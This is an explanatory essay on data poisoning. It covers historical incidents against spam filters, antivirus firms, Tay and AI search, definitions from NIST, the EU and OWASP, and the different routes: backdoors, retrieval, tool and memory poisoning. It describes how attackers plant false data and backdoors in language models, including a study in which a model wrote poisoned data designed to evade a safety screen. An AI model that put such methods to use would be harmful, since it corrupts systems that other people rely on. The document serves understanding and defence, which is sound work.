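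Fake reviews are also getting easier to produce. In *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Data Skeptic, the Walmart engineer Aditya Chichani discusses how people use fake profiles to promote items or sabotage competitors. The episode also reports that attackers now write fake reviews with language models. A language model can easily word every review differently, which removes the duplicates that Jindal and Liu used to label fakes in 2008. A detector trained their way would then learn from more fake reviews labeled as honest.

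## Did attackers corrupt training data, or only evade detection?

Spammers, fraudsters and fake reviewers all put false data where learning systems could pick them up, but few of them left any record of why. The spam-filter and fraud accounts are much stronger if some of these people meant to change what the systems learned. Three questions help to sort the incidents:

1. **Learning.** Did the system learn from the attacker's data, or only respond to them? A filter that lets a disguised spam through has only responded to it. If the owner then trains the filter on that spam, the filter has learned from it.
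2. **Intent.** Did the attacker want to change what the system learned? A thief who only wants one stolen phone call to go through does not, even if the call later ends up in the training data.
3. **Effect.** Did anyone measure harm that came from the learning?

An incident can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Users trained their filters on padded spam whether or not the spammers intended them to, and a group can announce that it wants to ruin a model without getting any pages into the training data. None of the incidents below clearly passes all three tests, though a series of attacks on antivirus companies comes close.

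### What the random words were for

Many people trained their filters on spam that contained random words, so those filters learned from the spammers' data. The filters' developers and users disagreed about whether the spammers wanted this.

The filter developer Zdziarski (2004) thought spammers were only trying to get their mail delivered. On 12 January he told a security mailing list that random words still got spam past poorly written filters but made it easier for modern ones to identify. He thought the spammers were too stupid to realise this. The next day, *Filter-foiling Gibberish Becoming A Spam Staple* (hcg50a, 2004) pointed Slashdot readers to Delio's article on the subject. One reader suggested another motive, arguing that the words were useful for "the long-term damage" they did to filters that keep learning. Users who had lost real mail to a damaged filter would have to look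 through their junk folders, where they would see the spam.

This gives spammers a commercial reason to damage a filter, which Kindred's suggestion of a denial-of-service attack lacked. But another reader, who had done his own research on filters, thought spammers hadn't done this yet. He wrote that they were so far using more or less random words, and that the real problem would come when they worked out how to "deliberately poison" the filters.

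The words spammers used support him. One reader received a spam with the subject line "deprecatory parrot bizarre dessert". Like "bedimmed", those words are too rare in legitimate mail for training on them to do much harm. Another reader saw a spam made up of key phrases from charities and political groups, and a filter trained on it might well start blocking the groups' own mail. But a spammer who only wanted to look respectable might choose the same phrases.

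The best evidence for sabotage is that some of the messages advertised nothing. One reader described spam that consisted only of three or four lines of random words. A spammer earns nothing when such a message is delivered, so evasion doesn't explain it. It might have been meant to poison training data, but it might also have come from a faulty mailing program, or from someone checking which addresses still worked.

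Stern and colleagues' objection also applies, since a spammer who padded his messages to spoil filters would have more of his own mail caught. Biggio and Roli describe adding innocent words simply as a way to mislead filters, which is probably right for most of this spam.

Nobody measured the effect outside experiments. One SpamBayes user in the Slashdot discussion reported that much more spam had been reaching his inbox for a week or two, even though he kept marking it as spam. That sounds like successful evasion, because training on padded spam should have made the filter catch more spam and lose more legitimate mail, as it did when Nelson and colleagues attacked the same filter in the laboratory.

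### Doctored files

In March 2013 many Microsoft customers called to complain that the company's antivirus program had put a piece of printer code in quarantine. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's research director for malicious software, took about six hours to work out why. He described the case to Reuters, whose report also ran as iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The attack had worked like this:

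1. Someone took the legitimate printer file and inserted a wad of bad code.
2. The altered file reached Microsoft, which classed it as malicious.
3. The genuine file looked so much like the altered one that the antivirus program quarantined it too.

Over the following months Batchelder's team found hundreds and eventually thousands of good files that someone had altered in this way. AVG also received waves of bad samples about four times a year for roughly four years, the last at the beginning of 2013. Avast found a large range of doctored network drivers, with duplicates for different language versions.

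The intent is unusually clear, whoever was responsible. An altered printer file can make an antivirus program flag something else, but it can't help a virus get past the program, which flags the altered file itself. Chung and Mok had described the same aim in 2006, when they tricked a signature generator into blocking ordinary web requests. As in the attacks on SpamBayes, the label was defensible, because the altered file did contain bad code.

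Whether the antivirus programs "learned" is less certain. Batchelder said that the industry's systems "were based on trust", but he didn't explain how Microsoft turned a suspicious sample into a rule for detecting others. This was data poisoning in the full sense if a program derived the rule from the sample, but not if the attack deceived an analyst into writing the rule by hand.

False alarms could also be caused in a simpler way. Security companies sent suspicious files to VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts on files and shares them across the industry. In an experiment made public in 2010, the Moscow security company Kaspersky Lab sent VirusTotal ten harmless files and said it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging all ten. Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web also ran a test, its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity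 (2015). It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did.

A company that copies a rival's false verdict on a file is much like a name server that stores a false record. It gives the wrong answer only for that file. The error extended further in the printer case, because Microsoft's program flagged a file that nobody had reported.

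The argument over these attacks has mostly been about who carried them out. *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, Reuters, August 2015) reported that two former Kaspersky employees accused the company of a secret campaign lasting more than ten years. They said researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying how competitors' products detected viruses, then injected bad code into common software and sent the results to VirusTotal anonymously. They also said that Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller rivals he believed were copying his products, and that the attacks peaked between 2009 and 2013.

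Kaspersky Lab denied it, saying it had "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors". The company said that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked Kaspersky's own product into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games platform Steam. Eugene Kaspersky called the story "complete BS". Sharov also doubted that his competitor had deliberately attacked anyone. He thought the real scandal was that some companies did so little checking of their own.

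The allegation against Kaspersky rests on two anonymous people who declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence connecting the company with the printer file. Vlcek, Avast's chief operating officer, had suspected that malware writers were behind the attacks and wanted some fun at the industry's expense. The accusation is unproven, but the evidence that the attacks happened doesn't depend on it, since Microsoft, AVG and Avast had all described them before the accusation became public.

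### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous supposed case of data poisoning. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and it was soon posting racist messages. The company suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

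He didn't say what the vulnerability was. PCWorld reported that many people believed it lay in the phrase "repeat after me". A user who began a message that way could make Tay post whatever followed, and on this theory Tay also added those words to its vocabulary.

Only the second half of that theory describes poisoning. A program that repeats an insult on request has not learned anything. If Tay later used the insult in a conversation with someone who had not asked for it, that would be good evidence that users had changed the system.

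Microsoft had encouraged people to think that Tay learned, promising on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. A news report preserved by the AI Incident Database attributed Tay's views to "nurture, not nature". But Microsoft's promise doesn't show how quickly Tay learned, or from what. One user's widely shared observation that Tay went from liking humans to "full nazi" in under a day doesn't show this either, because users' requests had also changed during those hours.

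Some of Tay's replies also appeared to be fixed. It gave several people almost identical answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, so observers suspected that Microsoft staff were editing its tweets.

The users' intent is just as hard to establish. Those who typed "repeat after me" wanted an offensive tweet to show their friends. Some may have hoped that Tay would remember the lesson, especially if they had read the website. Tay is a well-documented case of abuse, but without Microsoft's explanation of the vulnerability, it is weak evidence of data poisoning.

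### "Not spam"

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Google's Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

The SpamBayes formula shows what such reports could do to a simple filter. Suppose it has learned from 10,000 legitimate messages and 10,000 spams, and a word from the spammer's advertisement occurs in 1,000 of the spams and 10 of the legitimate messages. The word's score is

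0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001) ≈ 0.99.

The spammer now gets 1,000 more copies of his advertisement into the training data as legitimate mail. The word occurs in 1,010 of 11,000 legitimate messages, or about 9.2%, and its score falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.092) ≈ 0.52,

which is close to neutral. This is essentially the attack in Kearns and Li's proof from 1988.

It also lets a spammer choose the labels on his messages, which he usually can't do. On a free e-mail service, he can open or buy accounts, send his advertisements to himself and mark them as not spam. Bursztein described busy black markets in accounts, which attackers used to get round limits on each user's activity.

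Bursztein's main advice was to stop a small group from supplying much of the training data. If the filter in the example accepted at most five reports from any one account, the spammer would need 200 accounts to submit 1,000. He also recommended running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same mail to see how much had changed, and releasing it only if it correctly handled a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages.

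If Bursztein was right about the motive, these spammers were deliberately trying to poison training data, for profit, on one of the world's largest e-mail services. There is little reason to doubt him, since pressing "not spam" on thousands of their own advertisements would do nothing to disguise the next one. It makes sense only as an attempt to influence the filter or some other system that uses the reports. Bursztein didn't say how many of the reports entered the training data, or whether more spam got through as a result.

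He also used "data poisoning" to describe abusing feedback to hurt someone else. His example was a group from the message board 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in the app stores. Nothing in his account suggests that the group was thinking about a learned model, and most people who shill for a product aren't either.

### A false answer from a search

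By June 2026 the Reddit group r/poisonai had invented a story in which Vice President JD Vance died of rabies after infecting President Trump, who died two days later. The search engine DuckDuckGo then told people who asked that Trump was dead. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, concluded that the group seemed to have gotten misinformation into AI models. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, blamed "poisoned training or input data".

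DuckDuckGo's answers come from a feature called Search Assist, which the company says scans the web for relevant pages, writes a short answer from them, and links to one or two sources. The language model reads these pages as input when someone asks a question, and they don't change its training. In this case, the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result.

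The group caused a false answer by planting a page for a search engine to find. This resembles the search-result poisoning of 2007 more than an attack on training data. If the model had learned the false story during training, taking the page out of the search results would not have removed the story.

How quickly an attack works can also suggest whether it corrupted training data. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. The companies could not have trained new models on the page that soon, so despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found it by searching the web.

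Businesses do the same thing to sell products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that sellers of peptides had been spamming a Reddit group for "biohackers" to influence what chatbots recommend. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* described research in which text in a single comment could fairly consistently get AI agents to pass on spam or scams. In AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, said that r/poisonai and these marketers were doing much the same thing, which might be seen as poisoning or as a brand campaign, depending on one's point of view.

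These posts could still become training data later. Ford pointed out that AI companies are short of text written by people and value Reddit because it has so much. He thought they would accept some poisoned posts to get the rest. A post about rabies could therefore mislead a search feature in June and enter the training data of a new model the following year. Nobody has shown that this happened with the rabies story. The story would also be a poor choice for poisoning a model, since training data from the same web would include many reports of Trump being alive after 7 June.

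### Avowed poisoners

Other campaigns aim at training directly. The project Poison Fountain began in January 2026, and its website says its members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they consider them a threat to humanity. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, an insider told The Register that the members worked for major American AI companies. The method is simple:

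1. The project provides links to a supply of poisoned text, which it calls "practically endless". Much of it is computer code with logic errors and other bugs.
2. Owners of websites hide these links in their pages, where human visitors won't notice them.
3. The programs that AI companies use to collect training data follow the links and copy the text.
4. If the companies train on it, their models should get worse at writing code.

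The hidden pages recall wpoison, which fed false addresses to spammers' harvesters in 1997.

Artists had already tried something similar with Nightshade, a tool that subtly changes a picture so that an AI model trained on it learns the wrong thing. Its users have a more limited aim than the people behind Poison Fountain. They want to stop companies from copying their work, and a company can avoid the poison by not training on their pictures.

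The intent is explicit in both cases. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing data poisoning as both an act of protest and a real security concern. But evidence of the movement's success is much harder to find. Poison Fountain's supporters on Reddit hoped to be serving a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, according to a blog post on bubbles.town. That figure would measure how much text crawlers had downloaded, not how much of it survived the filtering that companies do before training. Landymore thought companies might be able to sift out the poison easily.

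Reddit, for its part, took no action against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the group was "clearly satire".

### The incidents compared

| Incident | Did the system learn from the data? | Did the attacker intend that? | Did anyone measure harm from the learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words in spam, 2003–2004 | Yes, when users trained on the spam | Probably not, in most cases | Only in experiments |
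| Doctored files sent to antivirus companies, until 2013 | Probably | Yes, whoever did it | Partly: companies confirmed false alarms but published no totals |
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | No, only the offensive tweets |
| False "not spam" reports to Gmail, 2017–2018 | Unknown | Yes, according to Google | None published |
| The rabies story on DuckDuckGo, 2026 | No, the feature read a web page | The group wanted to mislead AI models by any route | No, the harm came from a search |
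| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, by its own account | None reported |

Companies have reasons not to disclose how well these attacks worked, so the gaps in the last column are not good evidence that the attacks failed. Bursztein advised operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and publishing how far the false reports had moved Gmail's filter would have given attackers very useful feedback.

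Google could settle its own case most easily, by training one copy of the filter with the suspicious reports and another without them, then counting how much spam each lets through. It may already have done so, since Bursztein recommended a similar comparison before every release. For Poison Fountain, AI companies could check how many of its pages reached their final training data, then compare two small models, one trained with those pages and one without.

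Microsoft would need to publish its Tay logs to show whether the program was updating itself during those 16 hours, and whether it repeated users' phrases to people who had not asked for them. In the antivirus case, VirusTotal's upload records might help identify who sent the doctored files, and the antivirus companies' own records would show whether a program or a person wrote the rules that blocked the genuine files.

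The intentions of the spammers of 2004 are the hardest to judge, because any records they kept are probably lost. But people saved a lot of their spam, and its wording could offer clues. If every copy of a mailing contained different words, the sender was probably trying to stop filters from recognising it by its fingerprint. Sabotage would be a much better explanation for a large mailing that repeated the same everyday words and advertised nothing. Instructions from the mailing software of the time, explaining to customers what the random words were for, would be stronger evidence than the spam itself.

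## What the word covers now, and whether one word should cover it

The OECD's incident register filed the rabies story on DuckDuckGo under "data poisoning", although the search feature had only read a false web page. The incident would count as something else under both NIST's taxonomy and European law. Guides written for companies use the term more loosely, and several would include it. All of these sources apply the term to attacks that corrupt the data a system learns from, but they differ on how much more it should cover.

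### Three definitions

In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST uses "poisoning" for any attack on a model during training. The glossary distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model does.

NIST doesn't follow this strictly. The glossary puts model poisoning in the training stage, but the main text describes attackers who alter a model that has already finished training. The index of attacks also uses "data poisoning" more narrowly than the glossary does. For systems that classify or predict, it lists data poisoning only among attacks that make a system unusable, and puts backdoors and attacks on single targets under separate names. In June 2025 NIST announced that the page with this part of the index contains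 an error, so the narrower use may not be deliberate.

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning differently. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page defines data poisoning as an attempt to manipulate the training data set, and model poisoning as an attempt to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training". Developers often continue training someone else's model on their own data, so tampering with that starting model would be model poisoning. The article requires measures against both "where appropriate", but only for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in one annex of the law and on 2 August 2028 for those in another.

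Federated learning shows how the two definitions differ. Many devices, such as phones, each train a copy of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls some of the phones can send false changes. NIST calls this model poisoning and notes that researchers have designed most such attacks for federated learning. A false change is neither a training data set nor a pre-trained component, so the EU's definition doesn't clearly cover it. The legal gap may be small, because the same paragraph of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities.

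Neither definition of data poisoning covers a false page that a finished model looks up. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sorts the causes of unwanted changes in a model's output, hostile or accidental, by whether they affect the model, its training data or its inputs. The page that misled DuckDuckGo was an input, and Article 15 of the Act has a separate phrase for inputs designed to cause a mistake, "adversarial examples or model evasion".

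The non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes lists of the ten most serious risks for various kinds of software. On its list for applications built on language models, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defined data poisoning as the manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data". In pre-training, a model learns from a large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task. Embedding turns text into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings.

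"Embedding data" could mean the text used to train an embedding program or the documents that a finished program converts and stores. Only an attack on the training text changes the program's parameters. OWASP also doesn't always require an attacker for data poisoning. Its examples of the risk include users who unknowingly enter confidential information, and training data that nobody has verified.

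In August 2026 OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti, data and model poisoning dropped from fourth place to fifth, and the entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from HackerDNA, a company that teaches hacking, describes the harm as "baked in rather than injected at runtime". Yet it also lists retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, as a stage where poisoning can happen, and a retrieved document does its damage at runtime.

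### One false answer, several routes

Suppose a shop has a language-model assistant that should tell customers they have 30 days to return goods. A fraudster wants it to tell them they have a year.

He could attempt data poisoning in the central sense by posting the false policy on many web pages, hoping that a developer will collect them as training text. If one does, training on the pages adjusts the model's parameters, and the model may give the wrong answer even after the pages are gone.

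The attacker could also plant a backdoor, so that the assistant gives the wrong answer only when a question contains a trigger, an odd phrase he has chosen. NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learned to put any image with the patch in the attacker's chosen class. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the later input, so a backdoor attack combines data poisoning with something close to evasion.

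Attackers can create a backdoor without poisoning any data. *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* explains that some change the model's parameters directly, and others change the measure of error that training tries to reduce. "Backdoor" refers to the model's resulting behavior, which data poisoning is one way to produce.

In model poisoning, the fraudster might alter a free model and publish it under a respectable name, so that the shop downloads it. He doesn't need access to anyone's training data.

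The remaining routes don't change the model's parameters. Many assistants search a collection of documents, the knowledge base, and pass the relevant ones to the language model along with the customer's question. If the fraudster gets a false returns policy into that collection, the assistant may repeat it. NIST calls this "knowledge base poisoning", but classifies it as indirect prompt injection, meaning attacks through material that a model reads while it is working. NIST describes one attack that needed only a single poisoned document.

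An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, gives an attacker more ways to interfere. It reads descriptions of the tools it can use, such as one that looks up orders, and then reads what they return. In tool poisoning, the attacker writes false statements or instructions into the descriptions or the results. HackerDNA points out that a tool's response, a retrieved document and a customer's question all reach the model as one stream of text, with nothing to mark which parts it should treat as instructions.

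Some agents also save notes for later. If the fraudster gets an agent to save "returns accepted for one year", the agent may read that note in every later conversation. OWASP put "Memory & Context Poisoning" on a separate list for agents in December 2025. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of that entry, says the central problem is that an agent carries untrusted input forward. The planted text survives both the end of a conversation and restarts, according to Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06*.

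| Name | What the attacker corrupts | When the system reads it | Do model parameters change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | During training | Yes |
| Backdoor planted through data | Training examples that contain a trigger | During training, with the trigger appearing again in a later input | Yes |
| Model poisoning | The parameters, or the updates that change them | Whenever the model runs | Yes, directly |
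| Retrieval poisoning | Documents that the system searches | When a question leads to them | No |
| Tool poisoning | A tool's description or output | When the agent considers or uses the tool | No |
| Memory poisoning | An agent's saved notes | In later conversations | No |

OWASP's entry on memory uses the word even more broadly. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI06 Explained* lists context-window saturation among the entry's main forms of attack. The attacker supplies so much text that legitimate material no longer fits into what the model can read at once, and doesn't have to corrupt any stored record to do this.

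Companies have already tried memory poisoning for profit. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* relays a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers, who documented 50 attempts involving 31 companies over 60 days. The aim was to make assistants favour certain products in later recommendations. These companies' intent is clearer than that of the spammers of 2004, but they tried to change an assistant's notes, not its training.

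### Contamination has a different meaning

"Data contamination" now usually means that test questions have leaked into training data. It normally involves no attacker, unlike poisoning, and the leaked text may be correct.

Suppose a model would correctly answer half of a test's 1,000 questions if it had never seen them. If 300 of the questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers, it gets those 300 right and about half of the other 700, so it scores about 65% instead of 50%. The model may be no worse for having seen the questions, but its score is misleading.

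A developer could leak the questions on purpose to make a model look better. That would be fraud, but the victim would be whoever relied on the score. The remedy is also different. Testers can write new questions without retraining the model, but new questions would not remove a backdoor.

Older papers used the word differently. Nelson and colleagues' "contamination assumption" of 2008 was about poisoning, not leaked test questions.

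### Recent work on the central sense

Researchers still study attacks on training data, even though the word has taken on newer uses. NIST notes that developers collect text for language models from a wide range of public sources, which gives attackers many places to plant malicious text. For example, some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

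In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. The larger models had learned from far more text, so the same number of documents was a much smaller share of it. By contrast, an attacker targeting the simple detector that the Berkeley group analysed in 2006 needed more points as the amount of honest data grew.

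In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data that did little alone could create a hidden backdoor in small models once they added clean, contrasting data. Adding clean data is therefore not always a safe remedy.

Screening the data may not be enough either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told the language model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misbehave. After enough practice attempts against the screen, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

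In all of this work the attacker changes what a model learns, as Stern and colleagues did with a spam filter in 2004.

### The case for one broad word

In computing, "poisoning" meant planting a false record for a machine to look up later, as in cache poisoning, at least ten years before anyone applied the word to a spam filter. An agent's notes fit that older meaning better than a training set does, so people who object to "memory poisoning" as a corruption of the term are mistaken about which meaning came first.

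It is also hard to say why changes to a model's parameters should matter so much. A neighbour-based recommender doesn't need parameters like a language model's, yet researchers count fake profiles as an attack on what it learns. Both that recommender and an assistant with a knowledge base look up stored records. NIST describes retrieval as a way for "the internal knowledge of a GenAI model to be modified" without retraining.

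Someone who prefers the narrow meaning can reply that the recommender has learned nothing apart from the ratings, while a language model can still answer questions after the shop empties its knowledge base. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle what to call the attack.

The broad word has practical advantages too. A false post like the rabies story can cause trouble in search results and in training data. If a company gave these problems to two teams with separate vocabularies, they might investigate the post twice, or not at all. Some precautions also help in both cases. *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* recommends limiting who may change training data, watching the system for signs of attack, and keeping records of who did what. A shop could protect its knowledge base in the same way.

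A familiar name can also attract attention and money, because lawyers and managers are more likely to act on one danger they have heard of than on six unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues, cited in the same article, found that companies working with machine learning feared data poisoning more than any other threat.

### What the broad word confuses

Explanations of "poisoning" written for companies often list a broad range of attacks but give a warning that applies only to some of them. Mukherjee (2025), in *Understanding LLM Poisoning*, includes the manipulation of retrieval sources, yet distinguishes poisoning from prompt injection by saying that poisoning "corrupts the model itself". HackerDNA warns that nobody can patch a poisoned model, and that the remedy is to recheck the data, retrain the model or replace it. But when the problem is a false document in a knowledge base, the first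 step is to delete it.

The term can come to cover more attacks as one source repeats another. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* attributes the wider scope to OWASP and lists the three stages as pre-training, fine-tuning and "retrieval from external sources". OWASP's own text listed embedding as the third stage.

This can lead to bad advice. To prevent poisoning, OWASP's 2025 entry recommended storing user-supplied information in a searchable database, so that the operator could change it without retraining the model. It also recommended retrieval to reduce false answers. Both suggestions make sense if the danger is in the training data, but they give an attacker who can write to the database another way to attack the system.

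The same confusion can distort statistics. For the 2026 list, OWASP gave a community vote three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents one-quarter. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. If someone plants a false document in an assistant's knowledge base, the incident could count as data poisoning, as a weakness in embeddings, as prompt injection (if the document contains instructions), or as memory and context poisoning on the list for agents. The rank of "data and model poisoning" depends partly on how such cases are classified.

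Specialists also use the term loosely. *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* is mostly about training, but its examples of poisoning in practice include extremists who tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to influence Google's image search. They may have attacked a model, or they may only have planted misleading results for the search engine to find, as the attackers of 2007 did.

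### What changes of name have cost

Accounts of data poisoning begin at different dates. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* starts with work from 2012, *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning* with work from 2008, and NIST with work from 2006. The experiments by Stern and colleagues on spam filters and by O'Mahony and colleagues on recommender systems came before all three dates.

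Researchers overlooked related work partly because it went by different names. Someone who searched only for "data poisoning" would miss papers on "shilling", "causative attacks", "noise injection" and "malicious errors". Nelson and colleagues, who called their attack causative, might have found Stern and colleagues' earlier paper if both had used the same term.

But most surveys missed the work of Stern and colleagues, even though it used the word that later became standard. It was a university report on spam, outside the conferences where machine learning researchers usually published, so a better name would not have helped surveys find it.

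NIST's taxonomy expands RONI, Nelson and colleagues' test for harmful training messages, as "Region of Non-Interest" instead of "Reject On Negative Impact". Changes like this make older work harder to find, since anyone who searched for the new phrase would be unlikely to reach the 2008 paper.

This evidence supports settling on one name for each attack, but not using the same name for several. "Bayes poison" had two meanings, which also caused confusion.

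### Do the defences carry over?

The strongest practical argument for a narrow word is that each attack needs its own defence. But defences differ a great deal even among attacks on training data, so the same argument also counts against the narrow word.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* compares two such attacks on sets of small greyscale images, including one of handwritten digits. For each set, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others. In one attack, they gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels, errors that careless labeling could also produce. In the other, they added a white square three pixels wide to a corner of the chosen images and labeled them all "0". The table shows the results for two of the classifiers on handwritten digits, with 20% of the training images altered.

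| Training data | Logistic regression: correct on clean images | Random forest: correct on clean images | Images with the square classed as "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.05% | 94.75% | Not measured |
| Random wrong labels | 83.00% | 94.00% | Not measured |
| Backdoor | 89.80% | 94.25% | 98.84% (logistic regression), 100% (random forest) |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was hardly affected by the wrong labels but learned the backdoor perfectly. An operator who checked accuracy would notice the wrong labels in the first classifier, but would probably miss the backdoor in both. NIST likewise says attacks that make a system useless are usually easy to detect from standard performance measures, while attacks on particular targets are notoriously hard to stop.

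Other defences depend on details that the phrase "data poisoning" leaves out. Some programs look for a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger, but NIST notes that they generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern, so they have difficulty with triggers that vary. A publisher can release a digital fingerprint of each file in a dataset, which lets a developer detect files that someone has since replaced, but not text that was already false when the publisher collected it.

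Few of these methods would help with a poisoned knowledge base. Reconstructing a trigger from the model's parameters can't reveal a false returns policy in a separate document. Fingerprints would help only with documents that are supposed to stay the same, not with live web pages. NIST lists methods that remove instructions from outside text before a model reads it. These might stop a document containing an instruction to approve a refund, but they wouldn't catch a false policy or a mislabeled digit, because neither contains an instruction.

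On this evidence, "poisoning" works well as the name for a family of attacks, and "data poisoning" is more useful if it refers only to training data. "Retrieval poisoning" and "memory poisoning" are nearly as short and identify the part of the system an operator should check. This usage is close to NIST's, and the EU would not have to reinterpret its own definition. To choose a defence, an operator would still need to know whether the attack planted a backdoor or caused a general loss of accuracy.

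A fairly simple experiment could change that judgement. Researchers could take three copies of an assistant and put the same false returns policy into the training data of one, the knowledge base of another and the saved notes of the third. They would then try every defence on every copy and record how often the assistant still gave the wrong answer and how much legitimate material the defence removed. If checks on where a text came from worked about equally well in all three places, companies would have good reason to treat these attacks as one problem. If each defence worked in only one place, a broad entry on a list of risks would be of little help in deciding what to install.
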